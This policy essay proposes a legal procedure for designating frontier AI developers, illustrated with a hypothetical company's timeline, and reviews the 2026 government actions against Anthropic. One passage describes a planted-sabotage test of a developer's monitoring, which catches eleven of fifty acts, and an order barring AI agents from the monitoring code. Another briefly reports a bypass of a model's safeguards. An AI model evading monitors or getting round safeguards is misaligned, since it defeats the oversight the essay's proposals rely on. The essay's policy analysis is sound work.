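| 10 January 2028 | The board approves $1.3 billion for research that year | Norlund has two weeks to notify the authority |
| 24 January 2028 | Norlund notifies | Provisional duties begin |
| 14 February 2028 | Norlund argues that its best model is a year behind the leaders | Provisional duties continue |
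| 27 March 2028 | The authority designates Norlund after 45 working days | Full core duties begin |
| 27 April 2028 | Norlund appeals | Duties continue unless the court suspends them |
| About January 2030 | The court rules, if it takes as long as in Amazon's case | The designation stands or falls |
| 27 September 2030 | The authority opens a renewal review | Duties continue |
| 27 March 2031 | The three-year term ends | The authority renews the designation or lets it lapse |

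The two-week deadline comes from the EU's AI Act, and the single court comes from Germany. The provisional duties have no German model. They would require Norlund to keep all safety records, report serious incidents, and let officials test any model before release. Without them, Norlund could release its most dangerous model in the nine weeks before the decision. The duties commit Norlund to little if it wins its argument in March.

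In this example, Norlund loses because officials test its model and find that it trails the leaders at most tasks but matches them at breaking into computer systems. The authority could accept that the model is behind at most tasks and still designate the company.

The designation should last less than Germany's five years, since a frontier developer can fall behind in a single year, and it should start on the day of the decision. Norlund should be able to ask for release from the designation after twelve months. If the renewal review runs late, the designation should continue for up to six months to avoid a gap like the one that may arise in Alphabet's case.

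### The calendar and the pace of releases

A regulator that copied the German procedure exactly, started on 24 January 2028 and moved at average speed would designate Norlund around April 2029 and issue its first order against a specific practice around June 2031.

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, according to the Center for American Progress, and by 12 June it was offering newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. If Norlund released a major model every two months, it would release one before the authority decided on its designation under the faster procedure. Under the strict copy, it would release seven before designation and about twenty before the first order. The two-month figure is based on one interval at one company, but even with a release every six months, Norlund would release six models before that order. Ball adds that developers adjust existing models almost weekly.

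The German rule does suit this pace in one respect, because a designation also covers future products and the authority would not need a new case for each model. The appeal would be the slow part. If a court took 21 months over Norlund's case, the company might replace its whole product range before learning whether the designation was lawful. Its real protection would be a quick hearing on whether to suspend particular duties, and the law should set a deadline of a few weeks for that.

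### Which duties should apply at once?

If a safety authority had to impose each duty on each company by separate order, as Germany does with its prohibitions of specific practices, it would need thirty proceedings to apply five basic duties, such as testing and incident reporting, to six designated developers. A duty to test before release would also come too late for a model if the order were issued two years after its release.

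Duties that start automatically on designation would have less support from the German rulings, which relied partly on the fact that designation imposes no duties. A fixed list of duties can also fit new products badly, as with cloud computing in the EU.

The sensible course is to divide the duties by how much they interfere with the company. The core duties would begin with designation and would be the same for everyone:

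- a published safety framework that meets government standards
- tests before release and before wide internal use
- reports on serious incidents and on automated research
- protection of model weights
- access for government examiners

To keep such standards current, ARI suggests that a regulator revise them on a fixed cycle. If a developer demonstrated a stronger safety measure, the next version could require it. The regulator could loosen the technical rules if safety research advanced, but it could not reduce the public's margin of safety.

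Orders that change how a particular company operates would need a second decision after designation, as in Germany. Suppose examiners plant fifty acts of sabotage in Norlund's research systems in August 2028, and its monitoring catches eleven. The authority sends Norlund its findings, gives it two weeks to reply, and then orders it to keep its AI agents away from the code that runs the monitoring. Norlund can avoid the order by proving that another safeguard works equally well. If the evidence remains unclear, the restriction applies. At this stage the authority also has to weigh the cost of the restriction, which it can estimate because it now knows exactly what it wants to restrict.

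Two weeks may be too long if a model is already causing harm. ARI's 72-hour emergency power could deal with such cases. It would also allow officials to recall a model already in use, and a court could uphold an order only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. ARI would also pause work whenever the developer and the government disagreed about whether a safeguard was good enough, until they settled the dispute. A reasoned order with a right of appeal is safer, because ARI's pause would let officials stop a release simply by disagreeing.

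Models whose weights will be published need an earlier deadline, since nobody can recall the weights afterwards. The authority should have at least twenty working days, the period in the EU's Code of Practice, before the developer publishes anything.

### Registration, licensing and private certification

Several published proposals overlap with this design, and they differ most on whether anyone may stop a release. The mildest is a register, which Hadfield first proposed in 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly and defends in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026). Developers would have to tell the government, in confidence, how large their most advanced models are, what data they used, which tests they ran and what they know about the risks. They would not have to meet any standard. The threshold would be the point beyond which governments know too little about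 the models, regardless of how dangerous the models are.

Under Hadfield's unusual enforcement method, business customers would have to check that a model is registered, much as employers check that a new worker may legally work in the country, and would face penalties if they did not. This would reach foreign developers through their customers. Suspending a registration would also make it illegal for companies to buy the model. A register proposed for disclosure could therefore be used for licensing, and the law would need to set conditions for suspension as strict as those for any other order.

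Khan compares the federal rules that OpenAI and Anthropic have each proposed. OpenAI would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to evaluate models before release. But CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. Anthropic proposes a system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests. Anthropic would accept a stronger regulator, but it might also gain if the tests kept out smaller rivals.

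At first, ARI wants only government examiners to check that developers follow their frameworks. Accredited private examiners would share the work once there are enough of them.

Ball rejects a central regulator for frontier AI, partly for practical reasons and partly because of the political pressures it would face. Under his plan, competing private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers that volunteer. These developers' legal protection would cover misuse by their customers. Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have a related plan that would not depend on volunteers. The government would define acceptable outcomes, such as no increase in the risk that terrorists develop a biological weapon. It would then license private regulators to work out the technical rules, and each developer would choose its regulator.

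Competition between private regulators could produce better tests, but it gives each regulator a reason to be lenient with its customers. Both plans therefore depend on the government being able to tell a good private regulator from a bad one, which requires much of the expertise the plans were meant to make unnecessary. Designation is compatible with either plan, because someone still has to decide which developers must choose a regulator.

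### Delay and the cost of entry

The faster calendar resolves the objection about delay only for companies above the spending threshold. A small developer with a dangerous model could still operate for a year while the authority considered its case. The law could shorten this gap by applying the provisional duties from the day the authority opens an investigation and publishes its reasons. It could also allow emergency orders against any developer, designated or not.

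Others worry that designation would protect the leading companies. Khan calls the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's proposal a tollbooth at the moment a start-up tries to enter the leading group. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 2% of a newcomer's $1 billion research budget but only 0.2% of an incumbent's $10 billion one. The government could pay for its own examinations, as it does for many police and tax inspections, or charge designated companies in proportion to their spending. Newcomers would still bear their internal costs, but these are modest at that scale.

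Rules can also favour the leading companies because those companies help to write them. Khan notes that OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its evaluation methods together with the companies it evaluates. Those companies know the models best, so an authority can hardly do without their help. But it can publish drafts for comment and explain each change, which at least lets smaller rivals see what the leaders asked for.

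### Would designation look like approval?

A German designation is a warning about a company's power, but customers might see a safety designation as an endorsement, since it would show that the company was among the most advanced and that officials inspected its models. A hospital choosing between Norlund and an undesignated competitor might take the government's involvement as a guarantee.

Official statements about AI models can already create this impression. When the US Commerce Department partly lifted its restrictions on Mythos 5 in June 2026, Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had determined "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners. Tech Policy Press quotes the letter in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. A company could easily use such a sentence in its advertising.

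The law could forbid companies to advertise their designation and could bar its use in lawsuits. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* includes among its minimum conditions for a federal law that compliance should give a company no immunity and no presumption against liability. Ball's plan, by contrast, would protect companies from lawsuits to persuade them to join. A mandatory system does not need that incentive, and offering it would make inspection more valuable to the company than to the public.

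### Does the authority know enough?

The companies that build frontier models hold much of the knowledge about them. Hadfield contrasts AI with cars and medical devices, which regulators can buy, take apart and test with the help of published science. She sees a register partly as a way to train officials, who would receive disclosures from every developer and gradually learn to interpret them. Khan is more worried about timing. Two of the four risks that OpenAI's proposal concentrates on, loss of control and AI that speeds up its own development, have no accepted methods of measurement.

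Designating a company takes less expertise than testing its models. Accountants can check research budgets and chip leases for officials, and competition authorities do harder work of this kind every year. The second stage is more demanding. An order to Norlund about the sabotage tests would rest on an experiment that officials ran themselves and a court could examine. But an order based on a general fear that a model might escape control would be hard to defend until better methods exist.

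Khan suggests that because there are only about five leading laboratories, government staff could assess them faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. ARI expects the staff shortage to become a problem of volume as developers and releases multiply, and would give the authority special powers over hiring and pay. Under either proposal, the companies could still hire the same specialists, so the statute's budget may matter as much as its criteria.

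### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

A government could also use designation to punish a company it dislikes. The best available evidence on this risk is the US government's designation of a frontier developer in 2026, though that was under procurement law.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024 under contracts that barred its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted the right to "all lawful uses" of the model. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would name the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which would have treated it as essential to national security. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally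 designated the company a supply-chain risk. Lawfare identified only one earlier reported use of the two laws that allow such designations.

A federal judge in California annulled the designation under one of those laws on 27 August. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's entire justification was in a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. The Pentagon had granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after eighteen months of vetting, while the same contract terms applied, and had identified no supply-chain risk before 2 March. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than similar models. The judge found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a hearing beforehand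 and acted arbitrarily.

Under the other law, a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result, upholding a parallel designation on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the two judges in the majority read the statute as covering the risk that anyone might manipulate a product so that it stopped working, even with good intentions. They found that Anthropic met this definition because it influences how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version. They also found that the late notice did no harm, because the company had since had a chance to object and had failed, and that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic over a contract term, not its opinions.

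Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the statute as covering deceptive and subversive acts and warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute defends the Pentagon, arguing in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the California judgment gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a crucial supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose a different supplier, which nobody disputes it may do, but a weaker reason to stop defence contractors from using the company's products.

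The appeals judges had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, which applied a law with a narrower definition of risk. The outcome therefore depended in large part on how broadly the law defined risk, and a safety law that let officials designate any developer posing "a risk to national security" would invite the same use.

Court review also came late. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic went to the appeals court on 9 March, the judges refused to suspend the designation on 8 April, and they did not rule on the case until September. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects that the full court probably will, since it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since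 2018.

### The export controls of June 2026

The government's action against Mythos 5 and Fable 5 was closer to a safety decision. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the models for everyone.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the department probably used a type of letter that imposes an export licence requirement immediately, without the usual public consultation. Nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the export rules are a strained fit, partly because the administration had withdrawn the rule that would have covered model weights.

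The two sides disagreed about the facts. David Sacks said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards, that this method could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a report that the concerns came from Amazon's chief executive. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and exposed only minor weaknesses that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

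On 26 June the government let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining restrictions, as Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The episode lasted eighteen days, and the government published no criteria for imposing or ending the controls. Chatham House notes in *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) that the ban also cut off partner countries' cyber defenders.

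Either account could be correct. Published criteria would have required officials to test Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 in the same way and to explain any difference in treatment. Without them, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic's model was more dangerous or the company had worse relations with the government. The Center for American Progress accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But it warns that under secret rules the government could give one political party early access to a new model and refuse the other.

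Critics on the right also object. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* describes the letter as the compulsory approval that the June executive order had explicitly ruled out ten days earlier. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, had argued from the start that the order's voluntary tests amounted to involuntary licensing. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write standards and a defined process. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked for something similar days before the letter arrived, proposing that the government have the power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism.

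### How much would published criteria help?

A designation law could limit political misuse by covering every company above the spending threshold, so officials could neither single out one company nor exempt another without publishing a reason. The authority would have to hear a company before making a decision about it. The statute could also bar decisions based on grounds such as a company's public statements or the terms it offers government customers.

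These limits would bind only the new authority. Neither action against Anthropic relied on an AI safety law, and a new one would leave the procurement and export rules in place. To stop officials from turning to those rules, Congress would have to make the new procedure the only way to restrict a model because of catastrophic risk, as the July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act would have done. The Center for American Progress would instead attach disclosure and court review to any restriction on a model, whatever law officials used, and would consider letting Congress override the restriction. This would cover more of the ways officials could bypass a safety law, but an override by Congress would be a political decision.

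The emergency power is harder to protect from abuse because it has to work within hours, before anyone can hold a proper hearing. A hostile government could use it much as the Commerce Department used its letter. A 72-hour limit would have forced the government to defend its order in court by Monday 15 June, three days after the letter, and to present evidence of the flaw it said it had found.

Informal pressure is even harder to control. OpenAI agreed to the limited release of GPT-5.6 in June and waited until 8 July for clearance to offer it widely, so there was no order for a court to review. A statute could require officials to put every such request in writing and publish it within a fixed time, but a company that depends on the government's goodwill might still prefer not to complain.
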